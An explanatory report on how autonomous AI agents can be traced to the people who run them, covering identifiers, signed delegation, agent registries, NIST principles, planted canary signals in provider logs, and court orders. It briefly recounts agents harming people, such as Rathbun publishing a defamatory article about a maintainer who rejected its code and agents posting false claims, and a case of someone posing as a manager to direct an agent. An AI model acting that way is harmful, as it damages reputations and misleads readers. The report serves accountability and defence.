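Anybody can type a name into a profile, so the link to the person needs proof, usually a digital signature. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a single letter of the message, the check fails.

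Chan and colleagues consider an attacker who alters an identifier on its way to the recipient, forges one in a respectable issuer's name, or attaches someone else's genuine identifier to his own agent. Ordinary web encryption prevents alteration, and signatures expose forgery. Copying a genuine identifier is harder to stop because the copied signature is still valid. Chan and colleagues suggest binding the identifier to each of the agent's outputs, using technology that already does this for photographs. A service can also require the agent to prove, with each request, that it holds the identifier's secret key.

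Finally, somebody must be able to cancel the identifier if the key leaks or the agent misbehaves. Cancelling it does not stop the agent, which keeps running and can still use any site that doesn't check identifiers.

### One check, from request to decision

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that could do most of this with existing technology. The system builds on OpenID Connect, which lets people sign in to one website with an account they hold at another, such as Google. The company that vouches for the user is called the OpenID provider.

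Suppose Ana, the travel agency employee whose agent posted about bedbugs, wants the agent to post on a travel forum that admits only identified agents. She signs in to her OpenID provider and receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is. She then registers the agent, which gets its own token. Finally, she signs a delegation token, which authorises the agent to act for her. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, a list of what the agent may do and an expiry date.

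When the agent submits a post, it sends the tokens along. South and colleagues leave some details open, but a careful forum would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It confirms with the provider that Ana's ID token and the agent's token are genuine.
2. It checks Ana's signature on the delegation token and compares the hashes inside with the two other tokens.
3. It checks that the delegation has not expired and that Ana has not revoked it.
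4. It makes the agent prove that it holds its own secret key, in case a thief has copied the tokens.
5. It compares the request with the list of permitted actions.
6. It publishes the post and records the tokens with it, refuses the post, or asks Ana to approve it.

Suppose that Carl, posing as Ana's manager, tells the agent to announce that the hotel has bedbugs. Every check succeeds, because Ana did authorise the agent to post. The forum can find Ana within seconds, but its record contains nothing about Carl. The tokens are therefore good evidence for attribution but poor evidence of who directed the agent. Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov raised a similar problem at a 2026 conference, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. An agent can present a valid credential even if nobody has checked that its user wanted that particular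 act.

Ana could reduce the risk by giving the agent fewer permissions. South and colleagues recommend limiting which files, accounts and websites an agent can reach, since ordinary software can enforce such limits even if somebody tricks the model. Software can easily enforce a rule like "write only on this forum", but following "don't defame hotels" depends on the model's judgement. Ana could also insist on approving every post, whereas Rathbun's operator had told the agent to stop asking. However, South and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without reading.

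Agents that hand work to other agents complicate the check. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0, the protocol underneath OpenID Connect, assumes that a human is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from the user to one program. Developers who use OAuth unchanged for agents tend to let the agent reuse the user's token or give it a broad, permanent key. The records then don't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

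*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would make services check the whole chain of delegations. If S₁ is the set of actions that the user permits the first agent, S₂ the set that this agent permits the next, and so on, the rule is

S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ

Permissions can stay the same or shrink at each step but never grow. If Ana lets her agent spend $200, it cannot authorise another agent to spend $500.

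### Sessions, people and keys

The table compares instance identifiers and signed delegation with ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains.

| | Instance identifier | Signed delegation | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The company that runs the AI system | The user signs it, and an OpenID provider vouches for the user | Anyone can register an agent by sending a transaction |
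| What it leads to | A session, and a customer account if the company keeps that link | A user account at the provider | A blockchain address |
| Who learns what | Services see facts about the system; the company can keep the user's name to itself | Services see the tokens; the provider can follow the agent from site to site | Everybody sees the whole entry |
| Protection against copying | A link between the identifier and each output | Secret keys, expiry and revocation | Only the keyholder can change the entry |
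| Protection against lending | The borrower may ruin the identifier's reputation | The lender's account stays on the record | None, since owners can transfer the entry |

Signed delegation is the most direct way to trace an agent to a person, but how well it identifies that person depends on what the provider checked. South and colleagues would accept anything from an email account to a stronger form of digital identity. If Ana had opened her email account under a false name, valid signatures would lead only to that false name.

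Lending identifiers is a problem for every design. Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to lend an identifier because a borrower could damage its reputation. But they acknowledge that an owner could also use it himself and pass on what he gets, like an adult buying alcohol for a minor. People already rent out their bank accounts to criminals, so some would presumably rent out an agent credential too.

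ERC-8004 addresses a different problem, which is how agents from different organisations can find and assess each other. In the August 2025 draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), each entry consisted of a number, a web domain and a blockchain address, with no field for a person. Users had to check for themselves that the domain matched the agent. In the version that launched in January 2026, each entry is a token that points to a file describing the agent, and its owner can sell the token or give it away.

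In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They also searched users' reviews of agents for Sybils, which are accounts that one party runs while posing as many.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
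| Agents held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counts 386,665 agent registrations across 26 networks, but most of them are placeholders, so the total is a poor measure of how many agents are at work.

The reviews also show why a key is a poor way to identify a person. ERC-8004 forbids owners to review their own agents, but the registry identifies owners only by address, so an owner can evade the rule by using a second wallet, for less than a cent on two of the three networks. The owner's address may also belong to someone other than the releaser, because some platforms register agents in bulk and then distribute them. Still, nobody can delete an entry, and an address that receives payments can help an investigator.

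### NIST's work on a standard

In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency, launched an initiative on AI agents. The initiative's priorities include industry standards and research on agents' security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The same month, NIST staff published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asking companies how to trace an agent's actions to a human's authorisation and how to issue and revoke the agent's keys.

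They limited the first project to agents inside businesses, where an employer has more control over both the agents and the systems they use. They explicitly excluded external agents from untrusted sources, though they might cover public-facing agents later. This was a reasonable place to start, but it left out agents like Rathbun, which was an external agent from an untrusted source to matplotlib's maintainers.

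The paper drew about 650 responses, and NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses as well. On 27 October 2026 it published ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it can't alter.

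The record should name both the person who launched the agent and its current operator, because a victim who wants the agent stopped needs to reach the operator, who may not be the person who launched it.

NIST acknowledges that existing technology does not satisfy all ten principles. *AI Identity* singles out the lack of a standard format for chains of delegation, which both NIST's project and industry guidance treat as an obstacle to adoption by businesses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, told the 2026 conference that the agency was still looking for baseline requirements, such as how to tell agents from people and how to establish a delegation. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was also still inviting comments. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to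 use for AI.) The project is meant to produce a practice guide for organisations that want to use agents, which is unlikely to bind anonymous hobbyists.

### What platforms already require

Platforms can make rules without waiting for a standard, and several have done so. GitHub's terms of service have long allowed machine accounts, which people set up for automated tasks. A human must open the account, accept the terms, supply a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. GitHub also forbids programs to open accounts. Under these terms, somebody was responsible for Rathbun's account from the day it opened, however autonomous the agent was.

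But GitHub doesn't make the owner of a machine account put a name on its profile, and anyone can get an email address without giving a real name. There is no public sign that GitHub asked who was behind Rathbun in the six days after the article appeared.

X requires more public disclosure. Under its developer rules, automated accounts that use its programming interface must make clear what they are and who is responsible for them. Operators can also apply X's label, which marks an account as automated and links to the account of the person managing it. That account can also be pseudonymous, so the link may lead only to another invented name. X's removal of large numbers of accounts for spam isn't evidence that it enforces the rule about naming who is responsible.

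Matplotlib's rule requires new code to have a human in the loop who understands the change and can explain it. The maintainers enforced it against Rathbun by closing the request. The rule gives them someone to talk to, though they may not know that person's name, since contributors can use pseudonyms. An operator could also submit an agent's code as his own, but he would then have to answer questions about it, which is most of what the maintainers wanted. The rule's weakness is that unpaid volunteers have to enforce it, and Shambaugh became a target for doing so.

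Registration on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, included a step to link an agent to its owner, who claimed it by posting a code from an X account. Li recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) that the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone in early 2026. The site claimed to have 1.5 million agents, but about 17,000 human accounts operated them, an average of 88 each. Nothing stopped a person from using a simple loop to register more. 404 Media found that outsiders could use the exposed system to post as any agent.

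So a claim on Moltbook was weak evidence of who was behind a post. The owner was an account, and one person can have several. While strangers could write under an agent's name, a post under that name was also no evidence that the agent had written it.

Enforcement did reduce bulk posting. Li found that four accounts had produced about 32% of all comments, and that their share fell to 0.5% after Moltbook intervened. The site could do this without knowing who ran the accounts, because it only has to recognise an account to limit how much that account posts.

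### Disclosure without a name

Lawmakers have mostly required that people know when they are dealing with a machine, which is a much simpler requirement than an identifier. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A narrower California law forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

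Neither rule requires the agent to name its owner. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who receives the European notice may still not know which AI system they are dealing with or who runs it. Rathbun's website disclosed that Rathbun was an agent, which let matplotlib's maintainers apply their rule, but Shambaugh still had no one to contact when the article appeared.

The AI Act also exempts individuals from its duties for users of AI systems if their use is purely personal and non-professional. This exemption may well cover someone who runs an agent as a hobby, and many people who release agents anonymously are probably hobbyists.

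Disclosure is still useful. Readers who know that software wrote an accusation may be more sceptical of it, and a platform needs to know which accounts are agents before it can apply its rules for agents to them. But a law meant to help victims find somebody must also require a link to a person.

### Would anyone with bad intentions register?

The main objection to identifiers is that people who mean harm won't use them. A scammer can run a downloaded model on his own computer, where no company will issue an identifier or notice that one is missing. He can also steal someone else's identifier. Chan and colleagues worry that investigators who rely too heavily on identifiers could then accuse innocent owners, who may lack the expertise to show that the system failed.

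They reply that services can make it hard for agents to operate without identifiers. They compare this with HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. Browsers began to warn users about sites without it, and it gradually became normal even though no central authority forced websites to adopt it.

In one example from Chan and colleagues, a scammer's agent starts several others, each of which makes fraudulent calls through a telephone company. The company records each caller's identifier. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the callers back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might manage this anyway by tracing internet addresses, in which case identifiers would only save time. The example also works only if the telephone company refuses to connect agents that lack identifiers.

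A service can most easily refuse agents without identifiers if it expects only agents as users. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that services that also have other kinds of users may find it harder to require identifiers. On GitHub, for example, an agent can pretend to be a person. To prevent this, the site would have to test whether every user is human. Picture puzzles are becoming less useful as AI improves, and stronger tests would inconvenience millions of people who have never run an agent.

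Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limiting agents without identifiers instead of excluding them. Such an agent could still use a service, but more slowly or for smaller sums. These limits would help against spam and farms like the one on Moltbook, because both depend on volume. They would not have prevented the article on Shambaugh, because the agent needed to publish only once.

The objection is strong when applied to determined criminals but weaker when applied to careless people. Rathbun's operator, by their own account, meant no harm. If GitHub had required a verified owner for every agent, the operator might have registered or given up the experiment, and either would have been better for Shambaugh. An operator who cared a great deal about anonymity might instead have posed as a human contributor, but that would have taken more work and a deliberate lie.

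Without a simple way to get an identifier, people who run their own agents would have to rely on large companies. Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates automatically and for free. But Let's Encrypt only checks that an applicant controls a web domain, not who the applicant is. An equivalent for agents could prove that two posts were signed with the same key, but tracing them to a person would require a separate identity check.

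### Privacy and anonymous speech

If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, others can use it to track the agent's user. South and colleagues warn that an OpenID provider could follow an agent from service to service and build a profile of the person behind it. A personal assistant might shop, book doctors' appointments and read the news for the same person for years. Chan and colleagues add that advertisers or political campaigns could recognise such an agent and try to influence it, and that governments could force companies to reveal who owns it.

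Some of this is avoidable. The provider can give the agent a different pseudonym for each site, so that sites can't compare records. But then sites also can't warn each other about a harmful agent and have to report it to the provider, which can still connect the pseudonyms. Alternatively, the user can hold a verifiable credential, a signed statement that lets him reveal only the part a site needs. A forum could then learn that a verified adult is behind the agent without learning the adult's name. South and colleagues consider this better for privacy, but existing systems handle practical matters such as revocation more reliably.

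Requiring agents to carry identifiers could also threaten anonymous speech. A dissident might use an agent to publish evidence of corruption, and a public register of agents and their owners would help the government identify the dissident. The US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). A law requiring every agent to display its owner's name would probably face a similar challenge when the agent publishes its owner's opinions. The First Amendment does not stop a private platform from making such a rule.

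South Korea's experience with identifying human users is discouraging. From 2007 the country required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one internet company. The Constitutional Court struck the law down the following year, finding little evidence that it had reduced illegal posts.

Chan and colleagues would require identifiers only where agents can do the most damage, such as in large financial transactions or when contacting people. Such a rule would cover ColonistOne's 2,150 emails and an agent trading large sums in memecoins. It probably wouldn't cover blogs, where the case for anonymity is strongest, although Rathbun did its damage on one.

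Requiring a contact instead of a public name would solve part of this problem. Shambaugh offered to let the operator stay anonymous, and in the first days he needed somebody who could take the article down and stop the agent. A platform could require every agent to have a working contact and a verified owner whose name stays with the issuer unless a court orders its release. The issuer's files would still attract hackers and governments, so this is a poor solution for the dissident, but it seems a modest requirement for an experiment in fixing scientific software.

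## Finding the account and the person through provider records and court orders

An agent without an identifier can still leave a trail, because most capable agents call a model on a company's servers and the company bills somebody for the calls. But it is hard to match what the victim saw to the right calls in the provider's log. If someone complains only that an agent attacked them on Wednesday, the provider has no detail to search for in that day's sessions.

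Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, network logs, payments and court orders. But each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents may cause incidents faster than people can look into them. They propose a quicker way to trace an agent's behaviour to an account. Identifying the person behind the account then usually takes a court order.

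### Planting a signal for the provider to find

The method is to show the agent something distinctive, which Chocron and colleagues call a canary, and then ask model providers which account processed it. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, would do this on the victim's behalf, and providers would accept requests only from such parties.

Suppose GitHub had wanted to find MJ Rathbun's operator while the agent was still answering comments. It would have proceeded roughly as follows:

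1. GitHub comments on one of the agent's code requests and includes an invented reference code, such as QX-7R4M81.
2. The agent replies, and GitHub notes the time. It sends the code to each participating model provider, along with a window of a few minutes around that time.
3. Each provider searches the text that customers sent to its models during the window.
4. A provider that finds the code looks up the session and the account. It can then warn the customer, suspend the account or report the match to GitHub.

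Each provider searches its own logs, so GitHub would not see other customers' conversations. The short window also saves work, because the provider can ignore sessions that were not active then. Rathbun's operator switched between several providers, so GitHub would have had to ask all of them.

When an agent doesn't accept messages, the authorised party must guess where it will go next and leave the signal there. This is feasible if the agent keeps harassing the same person or works through a company's computers in order. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the signal and the search finds nothing.

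If the code is on a public page, somebody following the argument might ask a chatbot to summarise the thread within the same few minutes, and the code would then appear in that person's session too. The provider could guard against this by checking whether the matching session also produced the agent's reply.

A reference code is an exact-text signal, which the provider finds by searching for the same characters. Ordinary processing can destroy the code before it reaches the model. Speech recognition may mistranscribe a code read out over the telephone, and a program that summarises web pages may leave one out. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use signals carried by meaning, such as a caller's mood, the topic of a message or the layout of a page. These usually survive paraphrasing. The provider finds them with a classifier, a small program trained to recognise each property.

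One such property identifies nobody, since plenty of callers are angry. The authorised party therefore secretly picks k properties at random from a longer list and works all of them into what the agent will read. If K is the set of planted properties and S the set that the classifier detects in a session, the session matches when

|S ∩ K| ≥ m

With k = 5 and m = 3, for example, any three of the five planted properties are enough for a match. A higher m produces fewer false matches but makes the search more likely to miss the right session.

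### Results in three settings

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and hacking. For conversations, they generated about 200,000 synthetic chats of twelve turns each on everyday subjects, then had a language model rewrite some of the user's messages to include the signals. For web pages, they planted signals in 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. For hacking, they built fifteen puzzles in which an agent had to break into a small website, and put the signals in the pages the agent read.

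The search found every exact code planted in a conversation and every one that reached the model in the hacking tests. The best-placed codes on web pages still got through more than 60% of the time when another language model had first extracted the page's content.

The table gives some of the results for signals carried by meaning. The true-positive rate is the share of marked sessions that the search found, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked sessions that matched. The last column shows how many false matches that rate would produce at a provider with 100,000 sessions in the window.

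| Setting | k | m | True positives | False positives | False matches per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Conversation | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 200 |
| Web | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 10,600 |
| Web | 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 2,000 |
| Web | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 230 |
| Hacking | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3,600 |
| Hacking | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 1,800 |

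Chocron and colleagues also tested operators who tried to evade the search and found that evasion sharply reduced matches in some settings but tended to make the agent worse at its work.

A true-positive rate of 96% sounds like near-certainty, but it says little about whether a particular match is correct. If only one of N sessions is the right one, the chance that a randomly chosen match is correct is

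TPR / (TPR + FPR × (N − 1))

where TPR and FPR are the two rates. For conversations with k = 5 and 100,000 sessions, this is about 1 in 1,560. The stricter search with k = 9 improves it to about 1 in 250, but misses the right session about a fifth of the time. So the provider gets a list to review, and being on it is hardly evidence against anyone. Chocron and colleagues describe the output in much the same way, as a ranked list of candidates for an abuse team.

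The team could shorten the list with other evidence. Few customers make calls day and night for 59 hours, as the customer running Rathbun presumably did, and fewer make them just before each of the agent's posts. A second search with new signals might also help. If false matches in the two searches were independent, 1,500 candidates would fall to about 23, and the right session would match in both searches 93% of the time. The false matches probably wouldn't be fully independent, because a long, varied conversation is likely to match more than once.

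The published results may also overstate how well the method works, because the marked texts in the web and hacking tests were longer than the unmarked ones. The extra length gave the classifier more chances to find any property, planted or not, and Chocron and colleagues did not compare texts of equal length. Their false-positive rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions, so one more false match would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. The conversations were synthetic, and nobody tested the method on a commercial provider's traffic.

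No provider appears to have adopted the protocol. It misses agents that run a downloaded model, and it works poorly if one of the providers an agent uses refuses to take part. But a plain reference code would probably have been enough for agents like Rathbun, because Rathbun's operator gave no sign of altering what the agent read.

### When a provider will search and disclose

American investigators have already asked a provider to find a customer from the text of a conversation. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known warrant of this kind. The administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child abuse material told an undercover agent in a chat that he used ChatGPT, and described particular prompts and replies. The investigators gave these details to OpenAI and asked for the account holder's name, address, payment data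 and other conversations.

OpenAI answered with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The case suggests that OpenAI can search its records by text, but it doesn't prove that those records can identify someone. According to Red Hot Cyber's *What you write on ChatGPT is evidence* (2025), the investigators identified the suspect from personal details he had given the undercover agent.

Pfefferkorn considers this warrant acceptable because the text was so distinctive that it was very unlikely to match a second account. She contrasts it with a warrant for everyone who searched Google for a certain street address, which might identify an arsonist but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. By her reasoning, a search for a planted reference code would be acceptable too. A search by meaning that returned 1,500 accounts would be much closer to the street-address warrant, since the police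 would have a particular reason to suspect very few of the people on the list.

The Supreme Court considered a similar search in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police got a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building. Google returned data on 19 users for a one-hour window, and investigators narrowed the list until Google named three people, as Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* reports. One of them was Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty.

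The court ruled that the police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It left the lower courts to decide whether this warrant was valid. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says that nobody yet knows whether police can draft a valid warrant of this type, and that the ruling may affect other searches of large databases for an unknown suspect. Police who planted a signal and asked a model provider to look for it would be wise to get a warrant first. The digital-rights group EFF wants AI companies to resist orders to search everyone's chats.

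The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a private provider can generally search its own logs and suspend a customer who has broken its terms. Suspension may be the fastest remedy for a victim who mainly wants the agent to stop, and it does not require anyone to learn the operator's name.

Getting the name is harder. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), an American agency needs at least a subpoena for a customer's identity and a warrant for their conversations. The request must also "unambiguously identify the user account(s)", and an investigator with only a reference code cannot do that. OpenAI evidently accepted a description of the text in the ChatGPT case, but Pfefferkorn thinks a search that returned several accounts would violate this requirement. OpenAI makes an exception for emergencies involving a threat of death or serious injury, but an insulting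 article would not qualify.

The policy applies only to governments. A private claimant faces different rules, which depend partly on whether the Stored Communications Act covers AI companies. This American statute limits what email services and similar companies may disclose about their customers' messages. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does. She points out that for more than twenty years courts have treated what a person types into a website as a communication, even though only a computer receives it. The warrant to OpenAI also cited the statute, though she concedes that the investigator may have copied a standard form.

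If she is right, a private claimant can generally subpoena the customer's name from the provider but not the prompts. The statute restricts disclosure independently of the Fourth Amendment. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* (2026) overlooks this when it warns that private litigants can reach any data that the Amendment does not protect. The prompts matter because they may include the operator's instructions to the agent. To get those instructions, the claimant would have to identify the operator and then demand them from him as a party to the lawsuit.

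### Suing a defendant without a name

An American victim can start a lawsuit before knowing whom to sue. The complaint calls the defendant "John Doe", and the court may let the victim subpoena companies that could identify the defendant.

Suppose Ben runs his blog anonymously, and Maria Holt, the café owner his agent falsely accused of having been fined over spoiled meat, wants to find him. She would first subpoena the company that hosts the blog, which probably has an email address for Ben and the internet addresses he logged in from. Each address belongs to an internet provider, which she would then subpoena to find out which customer was using the address at the time. She would have to act quickly, because providers keep these records for a limited period.

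Claimants have used such subpoenas for decades. Skadden's *The 21st Century Federalist Papers* (2015) lists one to GoDaddy to identify a website's operator and another to Yahoo to identify someone who had commented on a message board. According to Bick's *Identifying Unnamed Online Speakers* (2013), courts used to enforce them almost automatically, and claimants filed thousands of lawsuits a year to identify people online. A company could therefore sue just to learn which of its employees was criticising it, then drop the case once it had the name.

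In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court made it harder to get a court order identifying an anonymous speaker. A software company wanted to identify people who had posted about it on a Yahoo message board. Under the Dendrite test, according to Skadden's *Trends In Protection Of Anonymous Online* (2018), the claimant must notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements and produce enough evidence to support each part of the claim. The court then weighs the speaker's right to anonymity against the claimant's right to a remedy.

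Delaware's Supreme Court simplified the test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). A town councilman and his wife had sued over anonymous posts about him on a local message board. According to EFF's *Doe v. Cahill amicus*, the couple subpoenaed Comcast, the internet provider, which notified the customers concerned. One of them, who posted as "Proud Citizen", asked the court to block the subpoena.

The court required notice and enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, which ends a case before trial if one side plainly cannot win. It saw no need for separate weighing because it considered the evidence requirement "itself the balance" (quoted in The IT Law Wiki). It did not expect a public figure to prove what the speaker knew or believed, since that is hard to do without knowing the speaker's identity. The councilman still lost because the court thought no reasonable reader would have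 taken the posts as statements of fact.

Many states now use some version of these tests, but they differ on the details. In *Mobilisa v. Doe*, a 2007 case about an anonymous email, an Arizona appeals court adopted the Cahill requirements and restored the weighing of interests that Cahill had dropped. The Ninth Circuit thought the Cahill test too strict for a dispute between businesses over commercial speech. *Ninth Circuit Unmasks Anonymous Internet Users* (Allen, 2011) criticises the court for making disclosure easier. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, someone who releases an agent that advertises memecoins would probably have less protection for their anonymity than someone whose agent writes about politics.

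Holt should do well under any of these tests. She can quote the sentence about the fine and show from public records that there was none. Shambaugh would find it harder, because much of the article accused him of gatekeeping and hypocrisy, which a court might well treat as opinion. He would have to rely on the factual errors and show that they damaged his reputation.

Agents also complicate the notice requirement. In *Cahill*, the claimant had to post the notice on the message board where the statement appeared. If Holt posts hers under Ben's review, the agent may be the only one to read it. Rathbun's operator, for example, had told that agent to answer comments without asking first. A judge might reasonably also require an email to the account holder.

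The tests protect a person's right to speak anonymously. If an operator opposes the subpoena because the article was his speech, he undermines any later claim that the agent acted alone. If he says the agent wrote it without his knowledge, he has a weaker argument that disclosure would punish him for speaking. He might still argue that he set up the agent to express his views, even if he never read the article. No court appears to have considered this problem.

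Courts have good reason to keep the tests strict. Gleicher (2008) notes in *John Doe Subpoenas* that anonymity protects both valuable speech and harassment that silences other people. The Department of Homeland Security sent Reddit 21 administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's approval, in the second half of 2025, according to EFF. Immigration officials had to withdraw some subpoenas for critics' identities after users or companies objected. When a summons to identify one Reddit user failed, the government turned to a grand jury, according to FOX 5 DC's *Anonymous Reddit user challenging federal subpoena that could reveal their identity*. The user could object only because they had heard about the demand. A quick, secret procedure for finding agents' operators would help victims, but it would take away everyone else's chance to object.

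### Norwich Pharmacal orders in England

English courts can order a third party to identify a wrongdoer through a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a drug company that wanted the customs authorities to reveal who was importing a chemical in breach of its patent. The High Court's *Cynthia Nkiruka Tooley v Associated Newspapers Ltd* (2026) restates the three conditions. First, someone must at least arguably have committed a wrong. Second, the claimant must need the order to take action against the wrongdoer. Third, the third party must have been mixed up in the wrong so as to facilitate it, and must be likely to have the necessary information.

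Even then, the judge can refuse if the order would be disproportionate. She considers how strong the claim is, whether the information is available elsewhere, and whether the order might expose innocent people to harm. A claimant who wanted the names on a list of 200 possible matches would probably fail on the last point.

The requirement that the third party be mixed up in the wrong has become a serious obstacle. Tooley wanted The Guardian to confirm who had given one of its journalists information about her. The court refused to order this, and BCLP's *High Court’s Refusal to Order Disclosure of Journalistic Source* (2026) emphasises that merely receiving information does not make someone part of the wrong. In *Davidoff v Google* (2023), an anonymous reviewer had used a Gmail address to open an account with Trustpilot, a review site. The judge decided he could not make an order against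 Google because the alleged wrong was posting the review, which Google had played no part in.

A site that hosts an agent's defamatory post has facilitated its publication, so a claimant can seek an order against the site. The agent's email company is in the same position as Google. The model provider's position is less clear, because its model may have written the defamatory sentence, which is much more than supplying an email address. No English court appears to have decided the point.

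Tomlinson (2025), in *Identifying wrongdoers*, suggests a way around *Davidoff*. The claimant first sues "persons unknown" and then uses a different rule, CPR 31.17, to obtain documents from someone outside the lawsuit, who need not have been involved in the wrongdoing. In *Kerner v WX* (2015), a woman had noted the registration number of a car whose occupants were harassing her and her son. The judge ordered the driver licensing agency to disclose the registered keeper's details, although the agency had done nothing to help the harassers.

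This route could work against a model provider once the claimant knows which account to ask about. But it covers only documents, and a court may be reluctant to use it to make a provider run classifiers over thousands of conversations. The judge must also weigh the unknown person's privacy. In *GovData v Indeed* (2024), an English court refused to give a company the identities of four people who had reviewed it anonymously on a jobs site, according to LexisNexis' *Norwich Pharmacal disclosure for anonymous Indeed reviews refused* (2024).

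### When the records lead to the wrong person

A court order can only make an intermediary disclose information it has. Intermediaries often hold names, email addresses, telephone numbers and payment details, but *Norwich Pharmacal Orders*, by the law firm Brett Wilson, warns that these may be missing or false. An operator can open an email account under an invented name and then use it to open his other accounts. Login IP addresses and payments are harder to fake, so investigators usually compare several records instead of relying on the name. If the operator paid in cryptocurrency, the customer records of the exchange where he bought it may help identify him.

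The name may also be real but belong to somebody else. An internet provider's records identify the subscriber, who may be a parent, a landlord or a café owner. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company traced an illegal download to an internet connection at an adult care home. Residents and visitors could use the connection, but it was registered to the man who ran the home. The Ninth Circuit held that being the registered subscriber was not enough to support a plausible claim against him.

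A model account can also lead investigators to someone who didn't run the agent. A thief who copies the key from a badly configured OpenClaw installation can run his own agent at the owner's expense, and the provider's log will identify the owner. An employee may have used the company's account. Before accusing the account holder, an investigator should therefore check who had access when the agent acted, and whether the account's other activity fits the same person. If the agent reached its model through a reseller such as OpenRouter, the model company may know only the reseller, and the investigator will need to send the reseller a second request.

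The company or the customer may be abroad. Tomlinson and Caddick (2010) found that applications to English courts were usually straightforward when the service provider had premises in England. Since 2022 English courts have been able to let claimants serve such applications on companies overseas, but a foreign company may still insist on an order from a court in its own country. A claimant outside the United States can ask an American federal court for evidence to use in a lawsuit at home, which helps because many of the largest providers are American.

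Police face similar delays. OpenAI serves customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, which generally expects agencies outside Ireland to go through their governments. OpenAI's American company sometimes accepts foreign legal process directly, but otherwise requires a request between governments. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that such requests to the United States took about ten months on average. The records may be deleted before the formal request arrives unless the agency asks for them to be preserved. The American company will preserve a user's data for 90 days at an agency's request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again.

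## Following an agent's money to a person

An agent that trades leaves another trail, and investigators can follow much of it without the model provider's help. Most blockchains are public, so anyone can look up the date and amount of every payment into or out of an agent's wallet. The ledger lists payers and recipients only by address, a long string of characters that people can create without giving a name. To link an address to a person, an investigator usually has to find a payment to or from a company that knows who its customers are.

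### From the agent's address to an exchange

Lena's trading agent falsely posted that a big exchange was about to list a memecoin. Suppose she released the agent anonymously and Omar, who lost $900 on the coin, wants to find her. The agent's profile gives its address, which Omar looks up on a block explorer, a website that displays the ledger. All payments in this example are in a stablecoin, a token designed to stay worth one dollar.

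1. The agent's first incoming payment was $5,000 on 3 March, from an address that Omar calls M.
2. On 20 March, after selling the memecoin, the agent sent $8,000 to M. The next day M sent $7,900 to a third address, D.
3. Five minutes later D passed the $7,900 to an address that handles hundreds of payments an hour. Tracing software labels this busy address as the main wallet of an exchange, so D is probably an address that the exchange gave to one customer for deposits.
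4. Omar's lawyer gets a court order requiring the exchange to identify the customer it credited with the $7,900. The exchange names Lena.

The payments are beyond dispute, but Omar has not yet shown that M belongs to Lena. It could belong to a friend who ran the agent and bought a motorcycle from her for $7,900. If the exchange's records also show that Lena withdrew $5,000 to M on 2 March, that explanation becomes much harder to believe.

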